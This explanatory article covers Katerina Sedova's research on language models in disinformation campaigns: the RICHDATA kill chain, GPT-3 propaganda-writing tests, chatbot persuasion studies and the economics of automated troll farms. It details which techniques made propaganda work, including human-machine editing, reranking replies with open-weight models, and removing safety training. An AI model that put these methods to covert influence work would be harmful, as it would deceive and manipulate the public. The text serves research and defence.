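# Katerina Sedova on Language Models and Automated Disinformation Campaigns

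## Sedova's work and how a disinformation campaign is run

Katerina Sedova is a Ukrainian-American technologist and security researcher who studies how AI changes disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread on purpose. She did her best-known work on the subject as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, and wrote or co-wrote three reports published between 2021 and 2023. She makes her argument most fully in CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a two-part series from December 2021. In it, she and her co-authors describe a disinformation campaign as organized work with identifiable stages, which AI can make faster, larger and more closely tailored to its targets. They thought that operators had already started using AI this way, and that governments, companies and the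 public could still limit the damage if they acted soon.

Sedova came to the subject from software engineering. She spent thirteen years at Microsoft, where she led a team that checked the quality of core layers of the Internet Explorer browser through six releases, according to *Katerina Sedova*, a profile by TechCongress, a fellowship program that places technologists in Congress. She then completed a master's degree at Georgetown and did research for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, where she co-authored a study of Russian state-sponsored actors, their tactics and the weak points of social media platforms. As a TechCongress fellow, she joined the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. She drafted legislation there and advised Senator Maggie Hassan on cybersecurity, according to CSET's *Katerina Sedova*.

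Sedova left CSET for the government. At the State Department, she coordinated work against Russia's information manipulation abroad, and she served a wartime tour as an assistant information officer at the US embassy in Kyiv, according to the Atlantic Council's *Katerina Sedova*. She is now a nonresident senior fellow at the Council's Eurasia Center.

Sedova led the December 2021 series, so its account of disinformation campaigns is more her own work than the GPT-3 experiments in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021). CSET called her "the reports' author" when it presented her public discussion of the series with John Bansemer, the director of its CyberAI Project. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested what the language model GPT-3 could write for a propagandist, has four authors, and CSET lists Sedova last, after Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser. She is also the last of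 six authors on *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint report with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and she finished her part before she entered government.

### The basic terms

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write new text. The user supplies a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or the first lines of an article, and the model continues it by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. When the May 2021 report came out, Axios wrote that GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could produce "eerily life-like text off human prompts". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Someone can fine-tune a model on small-town newspapers, for example, so that it writes like them without needing a description of the style in every prompt.

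An influence operation is any covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience thinks, and its content may be true. CSET defined disinformation campaigns as influence operations in which someone covertly and intentionally spreads false or misleading information.

Sedova gave an example of the wider kind of influence operation in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In remarks on C-SPAN that CSET collected, she said a hostile state could use a cyberattack "as an influence operation". The attackers would disrupt critical infrastructure, let Americans worry about fuel supplies and prices, and then amplify the worry to put pressure on the country's leaders. Because the shortage and the worry would both be real, fact-checkers would have no false claim to correct.

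### The seven stages of RICHDATA

The idea of a kill chain came to this field from cybersecurity. *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* (Schneier, 2019) explains that an intruder has to complete a series of steps, and a defender can disrupt the attack at any of them. Part 1 of Sedova's series applies the idea to disinformation under the name RICHDATA, an abbreviation of the stages. It describes how human operators work, in a process CSET likened to a digital marketing campaign with malicious intent. The Information Professionals Association's *CSET Study Unveils “RICHDATA” Disinformation Kill Chain* describes RICHDATA as a pyramid with seven levels: reconnaissance, infrastructure, content, deployment, amplification, trolling (or "sustained engagement") and actualization.

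Russia's Internet Research Agency is a useful running example because investigators have documented it thoroughly. The University of Melbourne's *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023) describes the agency as a private enterprise that carried out influence operations for the Russian government between 2013 and 2018. The agency fits a trend that worried Sedova's team, the outsourcing of campaigns to companies that provide influence as a service. Russian influence operations first targeted people in Russia and its sphere of influence, then expanded to the United States in 2014, according to New Knowledge's *The Disinformation Report* (2018).

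During reconnaissance, operators study what an audience cares about, what divides it and where it gathers online. They need to be able to watch the places where their targets talk and to measure attention. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), citing the US Justice Department, report in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* that the agency's staff tracked American social media groups by size, how often they posted and how many comments a typical post drew. Operators use this research to judge which grievances will carry a message, and Sedova treats that judgment as decisive. In March 2022 she said on MSNBC that a Russia-backed campaign of fake accounts aimed at Ukrainians was failing "because it is tone deaf". She argued that a campaign must connect to a grievance or contain some kernel of truth to have any impact.

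Next the operators build infrastructure, which in RICHDATA means the believable personas, social media accounts and groups that the message will come from, along with the money and premises needed to maintain them. The agency rented offices in Saint Petersburg in 2013 and bought credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers. The Computational Propaganda Research Project at Oxford mapped the mentions network of 2,648 of the agency's Twitter accounts.

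Linvill and Warren (2018) downloaded the agency's tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 and sorted the accounts into five types: right troll, left troll, news feed, hashtag gamer and fearmonger. Accounts of the same type behaved alike, both day to day and when news broke, but behavior differed radically between types. Linvill and Warren called the effort "industrial" and described it as a system of interchangeable parts, with each class of part serving its own function. An operator with such a range of accounts can choose a persona to suit the audience.

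The operators then have to produce content for the personas every day, including short posts, long articles, photos, memes and videos. They need writers who know the target audience's language and culture well enough to pass as part of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that in 2016 the agency's operatives posed as Americans and used intentionally falsified news articles and their own material. Language models affect this stage of a campaign most directly.

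CSET stressed that the flow of content has to be "ceaseless", and a recent experiment suggests one reason quantity might help a campaign. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, had 504 participants judge fragments of news. Accuracy at telling fake news from real fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30. The researchers call the trend exploratory because they did not correct for dropouts or for differences between participants. They also did not test an actual campaign.

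In the deployment stage, operators put the content in front of its first readers. The agency relied heavily on advertisements in 2015 and 2016, but operators can also use audiences that real people have already built. Sedova's team wrote of "hijacking legitimate online forums", a phrase that CSET quoted again in a 2022 article, and listed the means: fake human accounts, automated botnets, coordinated groups of people and digital advertising. The agency's trolls exploited racial and political identities to get inside distinct groups of authentic users across the ideological spectrum, according to *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*. Deployment depends on the earlier stages, because a post that reflects a misunderstanding of the group, or comes from an implausible member of it, will not spread far.

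Amplification spreads a planted post widely through bots, the platforms' algorithms, and tricks that get people to pass the message on. *Engaging with others*, an analysis of the agency's English-language Twitter operation from 2015 to 2017, identifies a three-phase life cycle in how agency accounts dealt with accounts outside the network. It concludes that this contact was key to introducing new troll accounts.

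New Knowledge counted 126 million people reached on Facebook, more than 20 million reached on Instagram, 10.4 million tweets, and over 1,000 YouTube videos. These figures measure output and exposure, so they don't show how many people changed their minds or even read a post to the end.

Trolling is direct, sustained contact with individual users, which CSET calls "the disinformation equivalent of hand-to-hand combat." An operator replies to users, argues with them and provokes them. This is probably the most labor-intensive stage per person reached, because someone has to answer each user in the right idiom while that user is still paying attention. The operator builds relationships with people who don't know whom they are talking to, and the last stage of the campaign uses these relationships.

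In the actualization stage, the campaign changes what its targets believe or gets them to act. Staff at the Internet Research Agency worked hard to recruit Americans. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues called the recruitment strategy "expansive" in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*. Hack Liberty's catalogue of incidents lists that passage under "recruiter persona".

The agency was still recruiting in 2020, when it ran a fake news outlet called PeaceData. As Nimmo and Hutchins recount, the operators advertised for freelance writers, paid them through PayPal, asked them to promote the articles to their own contacts, and recruited an unwitting contributor in the United States to run political advertisements on Facebook. CSET warned that once a campaign attracts genuine followers, it can take permanent root in a society, until nobody can tell it apart from real public debate.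 Deleting the operators' accounts no longer ends the campaign at that point, because outsiders are doing the operators' work.

### How RICHDATA compares with other kill chains

Others had built disinformation kill chains before Sedova's team did. The security technologist Bruce Schneier published a first sketch in April 2019 and a revised chain of eight steps that August. Two researchers at Meta, Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, followed in 2023 with the Online Operations Kill Chain, which has ten links. The three models divide a campaign into different stages, so the table can only loosely match each RICHDATA stage with its nearest counterparts.

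| RICHDATA stage | Influence Operations Kill Chain (2019) | Online Operations Kill Chain (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find the cracks in society | Gathering information |
| Infrastructure | Build audiences; conceal your hand | Acquiring assets; disguising assets |
| Content | Seed distortion; wrap it in kernels of truth | None |
| Deployment | Seed distortion | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement |
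| Amplification | Cultivate proxies | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement |
| Trolling | None | Targeted engagement |
| Actualization | Cultivate proxies | None |
| No equivalent | Deny involvement; play the long game | Coordinating and planning; testing platform defenses; evading detection; compromising assets; enabling longevity |

Schneier's *Influence Operations Kill Chain* mixes tasks with strategy and attaches countermeasures to every step. One step, "play the long game," is good advice to a propagandist but isn't a task that software could be given. RICHDATA's main addition is to divide the middle of a campaign more finely. It treats writing the material, planting it, spreading it and arguing about it as separate jobs with separate needs, so Part 2 of the series can examine what a machine might take over in each job.

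The tradeoff is that RICHDATA overlooks what operators do after someone exposes them. Schneier observed that Russia denied involvement in 2016 but let rumors of its involvement work in its favor during the 2018 midterm elections. Nimmo and Hutchins describe how the agency lost about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the 2018 vote, then falsely claimed that these were the tip of the iceberg and that it had already thrown the elections. Its audience mostly laughed. The claim was still a deliberate part of the campaign, but it doesn't clearly fit any of RICHDATA's seven stages.

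Nimmo and Hutchins also dispute where a chain should start. Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance, as RICHDATA does, but an operator who wants to look around a social network generally needs an internet address, an email account or phone number, and a profile first. The agency's history supports them, since the agency was renting offices in 2013, before Russia's operations turned to the United States. This matters to a platform's investigators, who may be able to spot a rare email provider combined with an AI-generated profile picture before the account posts anything.

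Their chain also covers scams, espionage and harassment, and it includes only behavior that investigators can observe or establish with high confidence. It therefore excludes a campaign's strategic goal and any change in its audience's beliefs. RICHDATA includes the change in beliefs, which is the hardest part to verify, but this suits a policy reader who wants to know a campaign's purpose.

The missing coordination stage is a smaller problem, but it shows up in current cases. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* describes a Russian network in which fake outlets and cloned news sites make a story look legitimate, bots and real users spread it, and a separate layer sets themes and timing. RICHDATA covers the first two layers but has no separate stage for the third. Analysts who want a single list of techniques can use DISARM, a shared catalogue with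 more than a hundred techniques under sixteen tactics, according to *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025).

The models differ most on whether breaking one link is enough. Nimmo and Hutchins hold that disrupting a single tactic can disrupt an entire operation, though they claim comprehensive disruption only when many tactics are blocked. Schneier was more doubtful, arguing that operators overlap steps, skip them or take them out of order, so defenders must work on several at once. Loth and colleagues take a middle position, that the analogy with hacking is useful for finding places to intervene but describes events less well, since a campaign can exploit people nobody studied in advance.

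The agency's staff ran advertisements, maintained five kinds of account and courted real users during the same years, and no stage had to finish before the next began. So RICHDATA is more reliable as a list of the jobs a campaign has to fill than as a timetable.

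## What GPT-3 could write and whom it persuaded

In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, Sedova and her three co-authors asked how much of a disinformation campaign's content a machine could write. OpenAI gave the team free access to GPT-3, which was not open to the public, according to CSET. The researchers spent six months using the model to produce misinformation, according to a WIRED article reposted on cur.at.

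The researchers worked with GPT-3 as a human-machine team, in which a person writes a prompt, reads the output, discards failures, corrects mistakes and adjusts the prompt for the next round. Micah Musser, a co-author, said on a 2021 panel that this quick back-and-forth gave the best results, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021). Many of the report's good results therefore came from GPT-3 and a human editor together. The researchers didn't expect automation to replace people entirely, writing that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA" (the Internet Research Agency), in a passage that appears in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021).

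### The six writing tasks

The team gave GPT-3 six tasks common in modern disinformation campaigns. It did best at narrative reiteration, producing many short, varied messages on a single theme, such as climate change denial. CSET concluded that GPT-3 excels at this with little human involvement. To demonstrate, the researchers built a mock social network, loaded it with five recent tweets from CSET's own account and had the model continue the feed. Musser said a few short tweets were enough for GPT-3 to match their tone, topic and slant. Short messages suit a language model because errors are more likely in longer texts. CSET's high rating applies only to the writing. The team surveyed people about Afghanistan and China, so the results couldn't show whether the climate messages would change anyone's mind.

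Narrative elaboration is a harder task, in which the model develops a short prompt, such as a headline, into a medium-length story that fits a chosen worldview. CSET judged that GPT-3 does this well and that fine-tuning makes its performance consistent. Andrew Lohn, a co-author, said that a small dataset and half an hour of training were enough to turn GPT into "a New York Times writer".

GPT-3 struggled with coherence. In a news article about the June 2020 protest at Lafayette Park in Washington, it called President Trump a mayor. The researchers vetted the article for such mistakes and passed it around CSET, where most of their colleagues had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written it, according to Breaking Defense. This tested only an edited article on a handful of insiders. Ben Buchanan, the report's lead author, was more cautious about the model's unedited writing,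 saying GPT-3 did not seem able to reliably write coherent, persuasive articles much longer than a tweet. According to the WIRED article, the team never showed its articles to volunteers.

In the narrative manipulation task, GPT-3 had to rewrite a real news story so that its tone and conclusion served a chosen side. The researchers collected five Associated Press articles about events not covered in the model's training data and told it to slant each one strongly for or against its subject. The rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), which covered the team's talk at the Black Hat security conference. CSET still rated the performance as reasonable with little human oversight. It admitted that the study was small, and five articles are too few to show how often the technique would fail.

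Narrative seeding means inventing new stories that could grow into a conspiracy theory. The team used QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, as its model. In a demonstration, they gave GPT-3 five tweets about election conspiracies, a few hashtags and the names of some states, and it produced posts that named a political aide not mentioned in the input. CSET found that GPT-3 easily mimics QAnon's style. Its tendency to state falsehoods, a serious defect in most uses, matters much less in this one. VICE reported that the researchers did not show the material to the public, for ethical reasons, so it is unknown how potential followers, who matter more to a conspiracy theory than style, would respond.

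Narrative wedging targets members of a particular group, often defined by race or religion, with messages meant to deepen divisions or provoke some action. CSET credited the human-machine team, rather than the model alone, with the ability to craft credible targeted messages within minutes. GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language, a tendency CSET called a particular concern. Crude stereotypes could also expose an operator posing as a member of the group, so a human editor who knows the group would probably have to catch them.

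### The survey on Afghanistan and China

The sixth task, narrative persuasion, is the only one in which the researchers measured the effect on the public. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against two US policies, withdrawing the remaining troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. The team tailored some of the messages to readers' political ideology or party, and people selected which messages to use. The researchers surveyed about 1,700 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and compared the views of those who had read the messages with the views of a control group.

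The messages shifted opinion on both issues. In the most widely repeated result, after respondents saw five short messages against sanctions on China, the percentage opposed to them doubled.

According to CSET's summary, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled. The summary doesn't give the starting share, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds. A rise from 10% to 20% would mean that the messages brought one respondent in ten into opposition, while a rise from 30% to 60% would mean three in ten. On the 2021 panel, the researchers also gave a smaller figure, that readers were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose sanctions. If 20% of the control group opposed them, doubling would bring the share to 40%, and a 50% increase would bring it to 30%. Both figures point to a substantial immediate effect.

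The test also favored GPT-3 because people had picked out its better messages, so the result doesn't show how persuasive its average output would be. It is still a fair test of a human-machine team, since a real operator would select messages too. It is weaker evidence for claims about persuasion at unlimited volume, because people need time to check each message.

The respondents gave their opinions soon after reading, and Musser acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about questions such as how long the effects last. They also read the messages as part of a survey, whereas someone scrolling through a social media feed can skip a post, see a rebuttal beneath it or distrust the account that posted it.

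The main result comes from comparing readers of GPT-3's messages with a control group, not with readers of a human propagandist's messages. It therefore supports the claim that five selected arguments can shift opinion on sanctions, but doesn't show that GPT-3's arguments do so as well as a human propagandist's.

Sedova and her coauthors replied to such doubts that their results should be viewed as a low-end estimate, because governments would have more money, more technical skill and fewer ethical scruples than a university team. Musser added that the arguments might not need to be very good if an operator could produce them in bulk. The reply is persuasive about the quality of the writing, which was bound to improve. It is weaker on attention, because a better model doesn't make people stop scrolling. The survey also didn't test Musser's point about volume, since respondents saw only a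 few messages.

### Comparisons with human writers

Three years later, a larger experiment compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda (Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues, *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, 2024). The researchers took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran and were probably aligned with those states. They gave GPT-3 examples of the kind of text they wanted and had it write its own versions. The 8,221 respondents were geographically and demographically representative of the United States, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

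Of the people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles thus raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, roughly five-sixths of the 23-point increase from the human-written ones. When people edited the prompts and curated the output, GPT-3's articles were on average at least as persuasive as the originals. This supports CSET's earlier claim about human-machine teams, and does so for full articles, which Buchanan had thought GPT-3 could not write reliably.

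The share who agreed also nearly doubled in this experiment, and this time the baseline is known. But the respondents still read an article given to them in a survey. In a university article that ISPR's *Study* reposted, Goldstein himself warned against assuming that a campaign is effective "just because AI is used". Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that a Russian-backed propaganda site has since used AI to publish more without becoming less persuasive.

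Other researchers found much smaller shifts on familiar domestic policies. Messages from language models moved support by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale for policies such as a public smoking ban, a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban, according to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Messages written by ordinary people worked about as well.

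The gap between 19 points and 2 to 4 arises partly because one figure counts people who agree and the other averages positions on a scale. The topics probably matter too. Many Americans have a settled view on assault weapons, but few have considered a specific claim from an Iranian propaganda article. Views on sanctions against China are probably somewhere in between, so a large immediate shift there is weak evidence about issues on which voters have already taken sides.

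In an experiment with tweets, people recognized disinformation less often when GPT-3 had written it than when real users had, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*. This doesn't show that the tweets persuaded them, because a reader who fails to notice that a tweet is false may still not care about it.

### From messages to conversations

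CSET's survey respondents read fixed messages, but newer models can reply to the reader. In RICHDATA's terms, this moves automation from the content stage toward trolling. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion through such conversations. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

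The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Based on the reported differences, the written message alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points.

A month after people had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. This partly answers the question Musser left open in 2021, though the study tested conversations with a newer model rather than five short messages. Because more than half of the effect faded within a month, an operator would have to return to the same people or time the conversation close to a vote.

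Personalization mattered very little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some conditions added details such as age, gender and party. On average this increased the effect by 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. That makes the tailoring by party in CSET's survey look less important. The result doesn't rule out wedging, because a wedging campaign uses knowledge of a group to choose which grievance to exploit, while this study fixed the issue in advance and varied only how the model argued.

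The most effective strategy was to tell the models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. It also made them less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. Yet when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. An influence operation that used true content could therefore persuade as well as a disinformation campaign.

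Hackenburg and colleagues also automated the selection that people had done for CSET. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. They tested this on a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, and it matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A propagandist could get similar help without a leading developer's permission or a human editor reading every reply.

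Elections are a harder test, because most voters already have a candidate. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. A third of the American effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes shifts of 10 percentage points or more among opposition voters in many cases. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). An undercover operator would not disclose this, so the experiment may understate the effect of hidden persuasion, but it may also overstate it, because the participants had agreed to listen.

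Newer models were more persuasive than professional campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, conversations with the models raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault had left that advertisement blank, so the researchers compared the result with an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study.

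An earlier experiment with an older model found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models seem to have become more persuasive than humans. However, the comparison involves unequal exposure, since the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which takes far more of a voter's time than a short video.

### Persuasion outside a survey

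Participants in all of these experiments were certain to encounter the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that certainty. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to using it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

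The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the hidden campaign would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21. In a separate survey experiment, both models behind the chatbot changed opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation.

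The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. The chatbot did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to jobs and money and had added features after the first five weeks to encourage talk about economics.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the small overall effect, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received the argument. The hidden version used a median of 54 words per conversation to argue its position, compared with 212 in the open version. People also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

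Velez and colleagues studied a company that manipulates its own users. A foreign operator with fake accounts can instead go where people already argue about politics, without waiting for someone to mention the economy. But a stranger in a forum starts without the trust that the chatbot had built over four weeks, and the other person can leave at any time. The 21-point effect came from people who stayed for the whole conversation as part of a survey. CSET's respondents read their five messages under similar conditions, so the doubling shows how selected text can affect people who are already paying attention to it. A campaign still has to get that attention through its accounts, choice of audience and amplification.

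## How automation changes the cost and conduct of campaigns

Part 2 of Sedova's December 2021 series considers how far software could also take over building accounts, choosing an audience and amplifying a message. As CSET summarized the argument, machine learning excels at finding patterns that people struggle to see, and people leave enough data online for an operator to use those patterns to target individuals. That would help mainly with reconnaissance. Language models and tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) would supply content, and would help with infrastructure because an operator can use them to impersonate people. For deployment, amplification and trolling, Sedova's team expected automated accounts that could pass for ordinary users and, with human operators behind them, provoke people with personalized messages. Actualization would depend on how well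 the other stages worked.

Sedova's team thought that text and deepfake tools were ready in 2021 and that convincing bots might follow soon. This forecast was less hopeful than the one in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which in May 2021 had treated automated disinformation as plausible but not inevitable. By December, the team called the use of AI in campaigns "not only plausible but already underway" and a future of AI-powered campaigns "likely inevitable". Part of the shift comes from the broader subject, since the May report was about language models and the December series also covered targeting and deepfakes.

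### Seven predictions and five unknowns

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, the joint report of January 2023, makes more specific forecasts and sorts them using Camille François's ABC framework, which divides an influence operation into actors, behaviors and content.

| Part of the operation | Predicted change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Propaganda becomes cheaper to produce |
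| Actors | Influence-for-hire firms matter more | Firms that automate their writing gain an edge over competitors |
| Behaviors | Campaigns get bigger | Automated text is easy to scale up |
| Behaviors | Existing tactics become more efficient | Operators can afford, for example, to test more messages on one platform before using them on others |
| Behaviors | New tactics appear | Chatbots can talk to targets one on one |
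| Content | Messages are more credible and persuasive | A model makes up for an operator's weak grasp of the audience's language or culture |
| Content | Propaganda is harder to discover | A model can word every post differently, so copied text no longer gives the network away |

The early evidence came mostly from stunts and experiments. One researcher fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Researchers also emailed 7,132 state legislators, with half of the emails written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference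 on others. These cases made it plausible that one person could imitate a crowd, but they didn't show that doing so would change anything.

The authors also named five things they could not foresee. They didn't know which new abilities useful for influence would emerge by accident from ordinary research, or whether propagandists would do better with purpose-built models than with general ones. They were also unsure how much governments and companies would invest, whether norms against using models for propaganda would take hold, and when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public.

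### When a model is cheaper than a writer

Several of the predictions depend on cost, which the 2023 report calculates in a simple way. If an operator pays a writer w per hour and the writer produces Lₕ posts per hour, each post costs w/Lₕ.

With a model, each post costs c to generate. A reviewer on the same wage, who can check Lᵣ posts an hour, adds w/Lᵣ. If only a share p of the posts is usable, the operator has to generate and check 1/p posts, on average, for every one kept. So a usable post costs

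(c + w/Lᵣ) / p.

For someone who uses a public model, or who reuses their own across many campaigns, c can fall to little more than the price of electricity. If c is treated as zero, the model is cheaper whenever w/(p × Lᵣ) is less than w/Lₕ, which simplifies to

Lᵣ/Lₕ > 1/p.

The wage cancels out, so low pay doesn't protect a troll farm's writers from replacement, at least while c stays negligible. For example, if writers and reviewers earn $12 an hour, a writer who produces 6 posts an hour costs $2 per post, and a reviewer who checks 60 an hour costs 20 cents per post. If half of the model's posts are usable, each usable one costs 40 cents. The two methods break even when only one post in ten is usable, because ten checks cost $2. In the report's own, similar example, the model is cheaper if a little over 20% of its output is usable and a person can read five posts in the time it takes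 to write one.

As p approaches 1, the cost in the illustration falls toward 20 cents, nearly all of which is the reviewer's pay. A better writing model can't lower it further. To do that, the operator would have to review faster, hand the reviewing to another model, or stop reviewing and accept the mistakes.

The calculation covers only the cost of the text. If writing takes up a quarter of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by 80%, as in the example, saves 20% of the total. Accounts and advertisements cost as much as before, and building a following still takes years.

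### After ChatGPT

The 2023 report, drafted largely before ChatGPT existed, said that propagandists in 2022 were limited partly by a lack of free online tools for producing state-of-the-art text at scale. Models were also awkward to use. In the report's example, an operator types "What is 15 times 37?" and gets another exam question back, because the model is only continuing the text. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a few weeks before the report came out. It was free and followed plain instructions, which mostly settled the question of when easy tools would arrive.

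Hanley and Durumeric, cited in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), found that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of synthetic articles rose by 57.3% on mainstream sites and by 474% on disinformation sites. ChatGPT can't explain all of this growth, since the count began eleven months before its release. A large percentage increase can also come from a small starting number.

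In choosing between general and purpose-built models, operators have mostly used whatever was available. Many used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, although OpenAI's reports naturally overrepresent users of its own products. Others run open-weight models on their own machines, and NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* warns that removing the safety training from such a model takes little expertise. No norm seems to have restrained the main state actors.

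### More articles from the same propaganda site

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had posted and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They could date the switch to AI to September 20 because the stories then stopped being word-for-word copies of other outlets' articles, and the operators carelessly published some with the model's notes still in them. These notes included a credit to GPT-3 and an explanation that an article favored Republicans and Trump.

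Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, had changed at the same time, and they didn't know what the operation cost.

This case doesn't fit the cost condition very well. The formula compares a model with a human author, but DC Weekly's routine articles had no author to replace. The site copied them, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, which was already nearly free. With the model, the operators could produce articles that a search engine could not trace to an original. They could also take stories from Fox News or translate Russian state media and give each one the slant they wanted. They had the model score incoming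 stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish, so it did some of the editor's work too.

Wack and colleagues also reported that the articles covered a wider range of topics. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when a text is spread more evenly over many topics, and found that it rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But they averaged it across individual articles, so the increase shows that articles became more mixed, which is not quite the same as the site covering more topics. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of broader coverage.

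The site published more after the switch, but its articles were no more persuasive. In a survey of 880 Americans, articles about Ukraine from before and after the switch raised agreement with their claims by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. This case supports the prediction about scale but not the one about persuasion.

The widest count of recent operations comes from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, of which 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. The service warns that its sample is not representative, since it doesn't monitor every region or language, and some of the rise could come from investigators getting better at recognizing AI. Better recognition alone seems unlikely to explain a 259% increase in one year.

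The EEAS describes synthetic voices and video as routine tools. Two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, used voice cloning, and operators used AI video to impersonate people during Moldova's elections. Before Germany's elections, fake accounts shared AI images of the country in chaos. The 2021 series anticipated this better than the 2023 report, which was deliberately limited to text. However, average viewers could easily tell that many of the AI videos from Storm-1516 and Overload were fake, and few people engaged with them.

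### New clients and old tactics

Actors have become more varied, as predicted. Researchers have identified an AI-assisted network that supported Rwanda's ruling party, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign on behalf of a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. A for-hire operator in Pakistan worked on it, with instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. The 2023 report predicted that cheaper text would attract small clients like this one, though nobody knows whether the campaign would have gone ahead without AI.

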